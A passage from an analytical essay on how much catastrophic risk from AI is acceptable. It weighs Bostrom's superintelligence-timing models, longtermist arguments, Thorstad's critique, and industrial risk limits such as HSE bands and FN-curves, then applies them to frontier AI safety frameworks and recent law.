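At a curvature of 0.26, a 1,400-year life is worth 14 times as much as a 40-year one, while at 0.9 it is worth only 1.4 times as much. Bostrom takes 0.26 from studies in health economics, and his range runs from 0.15 to 0.35, so 0.9 is extreme by that standard. But those studies concern lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows how people would value living for many centuries. Discounting matters more than his preferred curvature does. A discount rate of 3%, which he treats as medium, halves the limit.

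Still, the comparison doesn't need centuries of extra life to favour a launch when the risk is small. If the only alternative is never to launch, five extra years of life justify a risk of 11%, and about five extra months justify a risk of 1%. The comparison's weakness is that few people who want to slow AI down would choose never to build it if it could be made much safer in twenty years.

### How long to wait

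Bostrom's timing model makes waiting an option. Before the launch 2.5% of people die each year, and after a successful launch only 0.07% do. Safety work meanwhile removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year. If years aren't discounted, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after the launch, and r is the rate at which the risk declines. Below that level, the people who would die during another year of waiting lose more than the remaining people gain in safety. The formula gives these results for an initial risk of 50%.

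| Risk removed by each year of safety work | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

In the model, the best delay is short when safety work is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done. With an initial risk of 1%, launching immediately is best unless safety work removes more than 90% of the risk each year. In the invented example, ten years of safety work remove about 7% of the risk each year.

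Discounting at 3% makes people less willing to risk the years just ahead for distant ones, and lengthens the 9.4-year delay to 11.3 years. But if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can shorten the delay, because impatient people want the better life sooner. Better lives favour an earlier launch only up to a point, because once the improvement is large enough, the best launch date depends on people's chance of living to enjoy it.

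Bostrom's fuller model drops the unrealistic assumption that safety research progresses at a constant rate. Researchers make moderate progress until a system capable of superintelligence exists. They can then study the system itself, and the risk falls very fast for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, and more and more slowly after that. Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for the strategy these assumptions tend to favor. It is often best to pause for between a few months and a few years once the system exists, just before deploying it. In many scenarios it is also best to speed up the earlier stage, so that the period of faster safety progress starts sooner.

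The advice depends on the assumed burst of progress, for which Bostrom gives a plausible argument but no measurements. If studying the finished system revealed problems faster than researchers could solve them, hurrying to finish it would be a mistake. He partly allows for bad news in a version with safety tests, where developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. His simulated tests can identify a very dangerous system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They are also useless if the people in charge would launch regardless of the results.

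Medical progress could change the timing too. Bostrom calculates that if treatments that slow ageing by 90% were five years away without superintelligence, people could wait 50 years for superintelligence and face less risk of dying than in ten years at today's mortality rates. He treats this as a variation on the main case and doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are. For a young adult, that likelihood could be the most important number in the calculation, because it is the chance of a much longer life without superintelligence.

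Bostrom also lists ways a pause might backfire. A pause that came too early could discredit later ones, and work might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Computing power would keep improving during the pause, so progress could be more abrupt when it ended. The pause might also never end. He worries least about a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead time for extra precautions, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months.

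### Giving priority to the worse off

People differ in how long they can wait. An 80-year-old with cancer may have no other hope, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for the odds to improve. Bostrom argues that a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, should therefore favour an earlier launch than someone who weighs everyone equally. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. However, the old can count as better or worse off than the young, depending on the measure, and Bostrom considers four interpretations.

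| Who counts as worse off | Effect on the best delay | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|
| People with fewer years left | Shortens it | Leaves it open |
| People who have lived fewer years so far | Pulls towards lengthening it | Rejects it |
| People whose whole lives will be shorter | Shortens it in rich countries, unclear in poor ones | Finds it more plausible |
| People who may die before about 70, since years beyond that add little | Clearly lengthens it | Rejects it |

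He argues against counting only the years already lived by imagining a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that lets them live to 50. There is only one dose. He thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely because they have lived less so far, and this seems right, since both would otherwise have equally short lives.

The idea that 70 years make a full life is harder to dismiss. If it is correct, a launch offers the old little and risks costing the young most of their lives. Bostrom suspects that people find the idea attractive because old age now brings pain, illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that life stays valuable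 after 70, but the prioritarian case for waiting can hold even if it does. If the launch fails, a child of ten dies after one of the shortest lives in the comparison. A prioritarian who looks at how lives actually turn out has to give her heavy weight, whatever she could have expected without AI.

### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations, and that Bostrom is still responsible for its message despite calling it one perspective among several. Häggström also thinks the analysis misdescribes the people it does include, because most of them care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. He expects that the average person would refuse a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse. Bostrom never mentions consent, which Häggström regards as essential.

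Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In reply to critics, he added that it would be highly misleading to say that a 97% risk is acceptable, because that figure is only the level of risk at which life expectancy stops rising under simple assumptions. He does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct, but he thinks it may be part of a sounder view and is worth working out separately. He also argues that people's wishes for others may roughly cancel out, since the young want their parents to live just as grandparents want their grandchildren to. This answers only part of Häggström's complaint, because people can also want humanity to continue after their own deaths, and no similar wish favors taking the risk.

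Another objection starts from Bostrom's remark that the probability of doom can stand for the share of humanity that dies. In the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival should think the first is worse, because it will probably leave nobody alive. Bostrom replies that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, and that the second option guarantees a terrible inequality between the dead and the survivors. Both points are reasonable, but in making them he concedes that life expectancy cannot settle the matter.

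Some critics also worry that a society that cares only about the people alive at the time would put off the launch forever, since each year's population would want the same delay as the last. This doesn't happen in the timing model, because the acceptable level of risk stays fixed while the actual risk falls to meet it. Bostrom still thinks real decision-makers might keep procrastinating.

A small concern for later generations changes the result a good deal. If the initial risk is 50% and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, the best date for people now alive is in 8.8 years, which gives them a life expectancy of 774 years at a 32% risk. Waiting 22 years instead would reduce that life expectancy by about a tenth and lower the chance of human extinction to 16%.

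## Giving weight to future generations

If only people alive today count, spending ten years on safety work in the invented example leads to 60 million more expected deaths than allowing the technology now. But extinction would also prevent future generations from being born, and many philosophers think this loss is most of what makes extinction bad.

Derek Parfit gave the idea its best-known form at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to The New York Review of Books, the book launched population ethics, the study of how to choose when our choices affect who will ever exist. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was far worse than the step from peace to 99%, because survivors could rebuild and their descendants might flourish for a very long time. Counting only deaths gives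 the opposite ranking. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second only 80 million more. Thorstad notes in *High risk, low reward* that other philosophers add reasons that don't depend on counting the unborn. Extinction would end every culture and family, and would leave humanity's projects unfinished.

### Why safety outranks speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) assumed that ten billion people could live around each of the 10 trillion stars in our local supercluster of galaxies. He estimated that every second of delay in settling it would then lose more than ten trillion possible lives.

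That seems to call for the fastest possible technological progress, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a decade loses a sliver of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, and he accordingly valued a one-point cut in existential risk at more than 10 million years of delay. (His 2026 comparison with surgery gives more hurried advice because it leaves future people out.)

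In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom promoted a rule he calls maxipok, which says that anyone acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule doesn't automatically favour forbidding dangerous technology. If people could never flourish without a dangerous technology, permanently forbidding it would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity's prospects would be lost for good.

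Toby Ord, whose risk estimates Shulman and Thornley use, shares this priority. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and complains that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing such a catastrophe.

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) makes the most general claim. Strong longtermism holds that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future (starting about a century from now), and does much more good there than in the near future. The paper also argues that people ought to act on this when the personal sacrifice is comparatively small and the action breaks no serious moral constraint (as Thornley's *Summary* of the paper puts it). A charitable donation fits those conditions much better than a ten-year delay during which 100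 million people die.

### The invented example with future people counted

Greaves and MacAskill borrow rough estimates of how many people might live in different futures. The table shows three of these estimates multiplied by the half percentage point by which safety work reduces the risk of extinction.

| Assumed future | Duration | Future lives | Expected lives gained by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
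| Earth only, lasting as long as a typical mammal species | 1 million years | 10¹⁴ | 500 billion |
| Solar System | 10 billion years | 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Milky Way | 10 trillion years | 10³⁶ | 5 × 10³³ |

Even the smallest of these futures outweighs the 60 million extra deaths by a factor of more than 8,000. Waiting is better if extinction would prevent more than 12 billion future lives, since half a per cent of 12 billion is 60 million. At ten billion lives a century, humanity would reach that number in 120 years. This calculation counts a life that never begins as a loss equal to a death, the assumption that critics attack first.

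The same arithmetic counts against banning the technology forever. Over a million years, the technology would prevent ten trillion deaths, while the 0.5% risk that remains after the safety work would cause 500 billion expected deaths. So a government that cares about future people should wait for the safety work and then allow the technology. Counting 10¹⁴ future people raises the longest delay justified by the half-point reduction in risk from four years to about 50,000.

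Real spending proposals usually have a much smaller expected effect than half a percentage point. Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark for helping people now is mosquito nets, which save roughly 0.025 lives per $100. Thornley reports their estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems would lower the risk of extinction over the next century by 1 in 2.2 million. With 10²⁴ expected future lives, which Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate should reach, that comes to about 200 million lives per $100. With the Earth-only figure of 10¹⁴, it comes to about 0.02, slightly worse than the nets. The case from future lives for this kind of spending therefore depends on people settling space or on conscious digital minds, unlike the case for the ten-year delay.

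### People who never exist

On person-affecting views, never existing is not a loss, because there is nobody to suffer it. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, on such a view, the loss from sudden extinction would average about 40 years of life per living person. That would be a terrible disaster, but in the same range as world poverty and disease. If some people now alive could live to enjoy advanced technology, how soon it arrives also matters, as in Bostrom's later comparison with surgery.

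Longtermists reply that we can improve future lives as well as make sure there are some. Thornley's example is guiding the development of superintelligent AI so that the far future contains fewer bad lives, which he says matters on all plausible moral views. But it doesn't matter on the strictest person-affecting view. Bostrom points out that almost any action with a large effect on the future also changes who is born, by changing which sperm meets which egg. People who live miserably in 2300 because of a decision made today would not have existed under the alternative, so on the strict view the decision harmed no one. Most people will take this as a reason to drop the strict view, since it would excuse leaving our descendants a poisoned planet. On a milder version, future misery counts against a policy, but creating happy people doesn't count in its favor. Someone who holds this version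 can accept Thornley's reply and still deny that extinction is bad because it prevents future lives.

### If the danger never passes

Thorstad grants that future people matter as much as people alive today, but he doubts that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value. He argues that high estimates of the risk weaken the case for astronomical value.

Suppose that every century is worth v if humanity survives it, and that every century carries the same risk r of extinction. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

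v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

Now suppose that some action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival secures the present century, worth v, and the chance of everything after it, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these are worth v/r, so the gain is

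f × r × v/r = f × v

Removing a given fraction of this century's risk is worth the same however high the risk is. In a more dangerous world there is more risk to remove but less future to save, and the two effects balance exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk gains no more than one extra century.

Reducing risk is worth much less when the risk per century is high, even if future centuries will be better than this one. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 495 times the value of the present century when the risk is 2% per century, but only 4.5 times when it is 20%. If value does not grow, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century to come is worth only five-ninths of the present century's value at the 20% level.

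Defenders who think the current risk is high therefore need it to fall later. The astronomer Carl Sagan described such a pattern, in which a civilisation that survives its first encounter with powerful technology becomes safe. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, nearly all of the gain in the hopeful cases comes from

f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × value of the safe future

This is the extra chance of surviving the present century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by the value of the centuries after them. The table shows the full gain from reducing a 20% risk to 18%, in units of the present century's value.

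| Risk per century after the danger passes | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

So the danger has to pass soon, and the risk has to fall very low. Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting this and finds none convincing. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, but Thorstad finds little detail on how these would reduce the risk so sharply. Even if a country with 5% of the world's population began to act for everyone, it would protect only 20 times as many people, and Thorstad thinks the pessimist needs a far larger change. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety because extra consumption matters less to them. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas pessimists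 mostly fear new technology. Its hopeful result also requires societies to spend their resources optimally. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but would offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence or an engineered pandemic, at least in the near future.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage the risks. This is a large gap when the technology is AI. Defenders also don't need to be confident that the risk will fall. Someone who gives only a 1% chance to the best case in the table gets an expected gain of 1.6 centuries from that case alone, 16 times the gain in the constant-risk model.

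The ten-year delay also remains worthwhile under the model. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, on top of the danger from the invented technology, and each century contains ten billion lives, the expected future is 40 billion lives. Half a per cent of that is 200 million, still more than the 60 million extra deaths. Waiting stops being worthwhile only if the later risk is above about 45% a century. Thorstad's argument therefore weakens the claim that preventing extinction outranks everything else much more than it weakens the claim that preventing extinction can justify a long delay.

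### Tiny chances of enormous gains

A 1% chance of a long and safe future is perhaps worth taking seriously, but the same reasoning applies to much smaller chances. Greaves and MacAskill note that even a 0.01% credence that humanity fills the Milky Way adds 10³² to the expected number of future people. The expected number can therefore depend mostly on the largest future someone considers possible, even if they think it very unlikely.

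Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, tell a story about where repeatedly accepting slightly worse odds for a much larger payoff can lead. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and she accepts. He keeps offering new tickets, each for ten times as many years and 99.9% as likely to work as the last, and each swap looks worthwhile. After 50,000 swaps, her ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

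Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, meaning that it favors giving up any sure benefit for a chance, however tiny, of a large enough one. It may be timid, meaning that it sometimes rules out a tiny extra risk however much there is to gain. Or it may imply that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Expected value reasoning is reckless unless there is a limit to how good an outcome can be.

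Putting a ceiling on value is the natural way to avoid recklessness, which Wilkinson calls fanaticism. His *In defence of fanaticism* argues that avoiding it, with a ceiling or otherwise, has worse implications than accepting it. Under a ceiling, an extra happy life adds less value if the world has already contained a great many, so the best choice today might depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. It seems absurd that a health ministry should have to study the lives of ancient Egyptians when nothing it does can affect them. *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends a version of this argument against later critics. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must turn down attractive trades, and must often refuse to rank options the way they know they would if they learned more.

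Those are real problems, but recklessness has problems too. Beckstead and Thomas argue that it conflicts with some very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another, and that it requires preferring any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite payoff that is certain. Because both views have such serious problems, it is unwise to let a decision depend on the very largest possible futures. We can evaluate the ten-year delay without them, because half a percentage point is not a tiny probability and 12 billion is not an astronomical number of people. The dispute matters much more for projects such as a search for large asteroids, which by one estimate would cost $1.2 billion and lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 300 billion.

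### Better and worse ways to survive

Maxipok also depends on the assumption that survival is most of what matters. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a counterexample in which terrorists can make weapons that kill everyone. A world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but would permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5% through authoritarian control and lost diversity. If a free future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, yet someone following maxipok would accept the government because it removes the risk of extinction.

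Bostrom has defended the focus on existential risk by suggesting that likely futures are either very good or very bad, and that good enough civilisations tend to approach the best possible future. If so, differences between futures in which civilisation survives hardly matter. This seems optimistic, because a permanent dictator might learn what is good and not care, or rival groups might divide up space and use their shares very differently.

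Some people think preventing extreme suffering should come before preventing extinction. A long future could contain more agony than all of history, and in their view the happiness of others would not make up for it. Improving humanity's chance of survival also makes such a future more likely. In the invented example, they would care less about the half percentage point than about whether ten years of work made the technology less likely to produce lasting cruelty.

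*Beyond Existential Risk* sets out one argument for giving priority to preventing suffering, without endorsing it. Making a wonderful society ten times larger doesn't seem to make it ten times better, but making a hell ten times larger does seem to make it many times worse. If there is a limit to how good the future can be but no limit to how bad, then even a minuscule chance that someone turns the 10²² star systems within reach into places of torment makes human survival bad on balance. This reasoning is reckless in the same way as the devil's customer, and anyone who distrusts it when it is applied to wonderful futures should distrust it here too. But preventing suffering can still take priority without this argument if the chance of a terrible future is a few per cent rather than one in 10²².

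Thorstad thinks it is reasonable to expect voters to reject a government much more patient than they are, whichever future it hopes to secure. For the same reason, Shulman and Thornley would limit spending on distant generations to what citizens are willing to pay.

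## Fixed limits on acceptable risk

Cost-benefit analysts and longtermists disagree about whose lives to count, but both would accept almost any risk for a large enough benefit. Safety engineers usually begin with a limit instead. A regulator sets the maximum acceptable risk, and a company that wants to run a reactor or a chemical plant has to show that the risk will stay below that limit, however large the benefits.

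Working in this order has practical advantages. The company knows its own plant best and profits from running it, so it makes sense for the company to bear the burden of proof. A limit is also harder to bend if the regulator sets it before anyone has invested billions. And a limit is fairer to the people most exposed, because a plant can be worth having for the country as a whole while the few hundred families beside it face a danger that hardly anyone would choose.

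### How safe is safe enough

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out where the limit should lie. He looked at the death rates of activities people had long tolerated, assuming that society had found an acceptable balance between risk and benefit by trial and error. He concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than when others impose them.

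Dutch flood engineers later used the same approach. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives their scale of yearly risks of death: 1 in 100 for mountain climbing, 1 in 10,000 for driving a car, 1 in 100,000 for flooding, and 1 in a million for living near a factory. The engineers class flooding as an involuntary risk with some benefit, because people gain from living in a prosperous delta. A dangerous technology that also saves lives would probably belong in the same class.

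The weakness of this method is that people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't stop it. The method is even weaker for extinction, because no society has a record of knowingly living with that risk and finding it acceptable.

### Three bands of risk

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), chose its limits more openly. In 1988, after Sir Frank Layfield's report on a proposed nuclear power station, HSE published a document that compared nuclear risks with others and explained how it controlled them. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE applied the scheme to hazards in general, sorting risks into three bands by each exposed person's yearly chance of death.

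| Band | Yearly chance of death | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits |
| Tolerable | Between that limit and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Follow good practice, usually nothing more |

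In the middle band, an operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE wrote for inspectors of major chemical sites and has since withdrawn, gives a rough idea of what this requires. It valued preventing one death at £1.65 million in 2008, so a measure that prevents 0.1 expected deaths is worth £165,000. The operator would have to spend up to about that much if the risk is near the bottom of the band, and might have to spend ten times as much if it is near the top, because the guidance mentions ten as a possible upper value for the ratio of cost to benefit.

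Kaplan and Garrick argue that no risk is acceptable on its own. Their view fits this middle band, where operators must keep looking for safer alternatives, but conflicts with the top band, where HSE rules out an activity whatever its benefits. HSE does allow exceptions in the top band for "exceptional reasons", and it lets emergency crews briefly run intolerable risks to save lives.

The upper limits rarely make a difference. In 1999/2000 about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Outright bans are also rare, and one of HSE's few examples is 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises so easily that exposure is very hard to control. The ban is the scheme's closest precedent for a technology that nobody knows how to make safe, although industry had alternatives to the chemical.

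In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals that limit nuclear risks to a small fraction of the other risks people face. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt accidental death for an average person living nearby. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. If other accidents kill 1 person in 2,000 each year, the first goal allows an extra annual risk of 1 in 2 million. The goals were never binding, but they influenced how the commission judged proposals to make existing plants safer.

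These British and American limits cap the risk to each individual, regardless of how many people face it. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a fault that kills one in 100,000 owners each year. A death is rare if the maker sells 1,000 cars, but 100 people die every year if it sells 10 million, even though each owner's risk is the same. A technology that gave everyone alive a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of dying would just meet the British limit for the public. If it could only kill everyone at once, humanity would have about a 1% chance of extinction every century.

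### Limits on accidents that kill many people

For large accidents, regulators take the kind of curve that Kaplan and Garrick recommended and draw a limit line on the same graph. A plant passes if its whole curve stays on or below the line. Engineers call the curve an FN-curve, because it plots the frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people. The usual limit is

F(N) ≤ C / N^α

C is the highest allowed frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and α controls how quickly the allowed frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer if α is 1, and a hundred times rarer if α is 2.

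HSE gives only one point on such a line. An accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. This figure comes from a group of plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable once the operators had made improvements. HSE's guidance for chemical sites extends the point into a line with an α of 1, which allows 0.01/N. The Dutch line for industrial sites has an α of 2 and allows 0.001/N². The table extends both lines to the death of everyone alive.

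| Deaths in one accident | British line: at most once in | Dutch line: at most once in |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 years | 2.5 million years |
| 1,000 | 100,000 years | 1 billion years |
| 8 billion | 800 billion years | 6.4 × 10²² years |

If the British and Dutch lines were extended to extinction, its yearly chance would have to be below about 1 in 10¹² on the British line and about 1 in 10²³ on the Dutch one. HSE never proposed this extension, and warned that its figure might not suit even a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium. The calculation shows that the rules for industrial sites carry over poorly to extinction, because the British line would then be 80 million times stricter than the individual limit of 1 in 10,000.

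### Why nobody can demonstrate such figures

An accident-free record cannot show that a risk is this small. Under the rule in the first section, the estimate would fall to the British figure only after about 800 billion years without a disaster, and the universe is less than 14 billion years old. Even a limit of 1 in 10,000 would require 9,998 deployments without a disaster, so the record cannot help us decide whether to allow the first deployment, which might kill everyone.

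Engineers handle rare failures by dividing a system into parts they can test. Suppose a disaster requires four safeguards to fail in the same year, and each fails once in 1,000 years. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10¹² a year. But if a single cause, such as a flaw in the software they share, has a 1-in-a-million chance a year of disabling all four, the risk is about a million times higher.

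The analysis may also be wrong. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the analysts have overlooked something important, and that the yearly risk would then be 1 in a million. This possibility alone adds a yearly risk of 1 in a billion, 800 times what the British line allows. No analysis of a new technology is reliable enough to make that addition negligible. A regulator who insisted on proof that the risk was below the line would have to forbid anything with a conceivable route to extinction, including some technologies that would reduce other dangers. HSE makes a milder complaint about absolute limits in general, saying that they can push regulators towards worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality.

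### Inconsistent verdicts

Limit lines would have a logical problem even if every frequency were known. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, showed that the same risks can pass or fail a limit line depending on how a regulator groups them. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give a numerical example with a limit of 1/N.

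Suppose one plant has an accident every 10 years that kills 10 people, and another has an accident every 100 years that kills 100. Both exactly meet a limit of 1/N a year on accidents that kill at least N people. If a regulator considers the plants together, the limit doubles to 2/N. Accidents that kill at least 10 people happen 0.11 times a year, against a limit of 0.2, and accidents that kill at least 100 happen 0.01 times a year, against a limit of 0.02. The pair therefore uses at most 55% of its allowance, although two plants that are each just tolerable should be just tolerable as a pair.

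Now suppose both plants become 80% more dangerous. Each fails the test on its own, but together they pass, with a frequency of 0.198 against an allowance of 0.2. Keeping the original limit for the pair doesn't help, because then two plants that each pass can fail together. Either way, a company could change the result of the test by merging or splitting its plants, without making anybody safer.

The test is flawed because it depends only on the point where a plant's curve comes closest to the limit. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* compares a plant that can have only one size of accident with another whose curve follows the limit up to 1,000 deaths. Both barely pass, but the second has 7.5 times as many expected deaths. If its curve followed the limit up to eight billion deaths, the ratio could reach about 23.

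Evans and Verlander would minimise expected harm instead, which gives the same answer however the plants are grouped. HSE moved partway towards this in its guidance for chemical sites. It preferred to use expected deaths to judge whether an operator had done enough, because researchers had questioned giving large accidents extra weight.

Defenders of limit lines can reply that regulators use them as guides. HSE describes its criteria as guidelines to be read with common sense. Dutch authorities have to justify accepting a risk whether it falls above or below their line. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, still treats the tolerability of risk as central to its decisions, alongside wider factors. This is a good reply for chemical plants, since a line that prompts closer scrutiny can be useful without being perfectly consistent. But if officials can set the line aside when the benefits look large,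 it loses much of its value as a safeguard against the temptation of those benefits.

### Capability thresholds for AI

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed applying risk limits to AI. For example, a company might limit how much a system may increase the probability that criminals cause a given amount of damage. They thought estimates of such probabilities were too unreliable for companies to base release decisions on them directly. They recommended that companies instead use a risk limit to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability that trigger safeguards, and base most decisions on those thresholds.

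Companies can test what a system can do more easily than they can estimate how much harm will follow. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the thresholds that developers had published for cyberattacks. OpenAI has two levels. It rates a system High if, for example, the system can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It rates a system Critical if the system can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. The start-up Magic uses a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs as one of its signs of danger. Meta bases its thresholds on outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected company network.

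None of these definitions gives the chance of an attack or the number of people it would harm. Jackson and colleagues argue that many thresholds rest only on capability tests or narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence about real attacks. They want to use probability models to link test results to harm. Without such a link, a threshold marks the point at which a company becomes concerned, and outsiders can't tell whether it corresponds to a risk of 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million.

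*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the published policies of twelve developers against practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Under its benchmark, a company first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. For each danger sign, it then sets how strong its safeguards must be, and uses a risk model to show that safeguards of that strength would keep the risk below the limit. The company pauses if its safeguards are weaker than required.

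All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and the median score for the policies as a whole was 18%. Many policies rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The exact percentages matter less than this pattern, because the graders' organisation helped design the benchmark and the grades cover what companies wrote rather than what they did. So most developers adopted the capability thresholds that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended, but not the risk limits that were meant to determine those thresholds.

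### What the law asks for

European and Californian law now refer to these policies, but neither fixes a level of acceptable risk. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter choose their own criteria for accepting risk, but they must define them in advance, using measurable tiers based at least partly on capabilities. They must also leave a safety margin and proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

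California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law defines catastrophic risk partly as a material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident. HSE uses almost the same number of deaths, but unlike SB 53 it also limits how often such an accident may happen.

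Both laws make it easier to notice when a company weakens its standards, but a company with lax standards can still comply. In nuclear power or aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable level of risk and the operator has to show that it meets that level, whereas AI developers largely do both.

### Risk compared with what already exists

Some developers count only marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to a baseline such as what existing tools already allow. Amazon's threshold for cyberattacks, for instance, covers help beyond what other public research or tools provide. This is a reasonable way to judge a single decision, because withholding a program protects hardly anyone if criminals can already download one that does the same thing.

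A limit on added risk can let the total risk grow if the baseline moves. Suppose each developer may release any model that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. After ten releases, that chance could have risen by one percentage point, even though every developer kept to the limit. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. HSE guards against a similar problem by assessing all of one company's chemical units at a site as a single activity. For AI, regulators could fix the baseline at a particular date or cap the total risk from all developers. A cap would be better, but someone would have to divide it among the developers.

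Competition affected Anthropic's policy as well. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that less careful developers may take the lead if a careful one stops alone, which could well be true. But the change makes the pledge weakest when several companies are racing closely, which is also when each is most tempted to neglect safety. A chemical company can't exceed HSE's limit because a rival would. This is fair because the rival faces the same limit, but no regulator sets a common limit for AI developers worldwide.

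Thresholds can also leave open what a company will do once a model crosses them. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is not clear who has the final say. For example, a company whose model reached OpenAI's Critical level might release it but let only a few trusted testers use its full cyber abilities. This could be sensible, because much of the danger depends on who can use those abilities. A safety engineer would also want to know how often the restrictions fail and how much damage would follow, but the definition of Critical limits neither.

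### The invented example under a limit of 1 in 10,000

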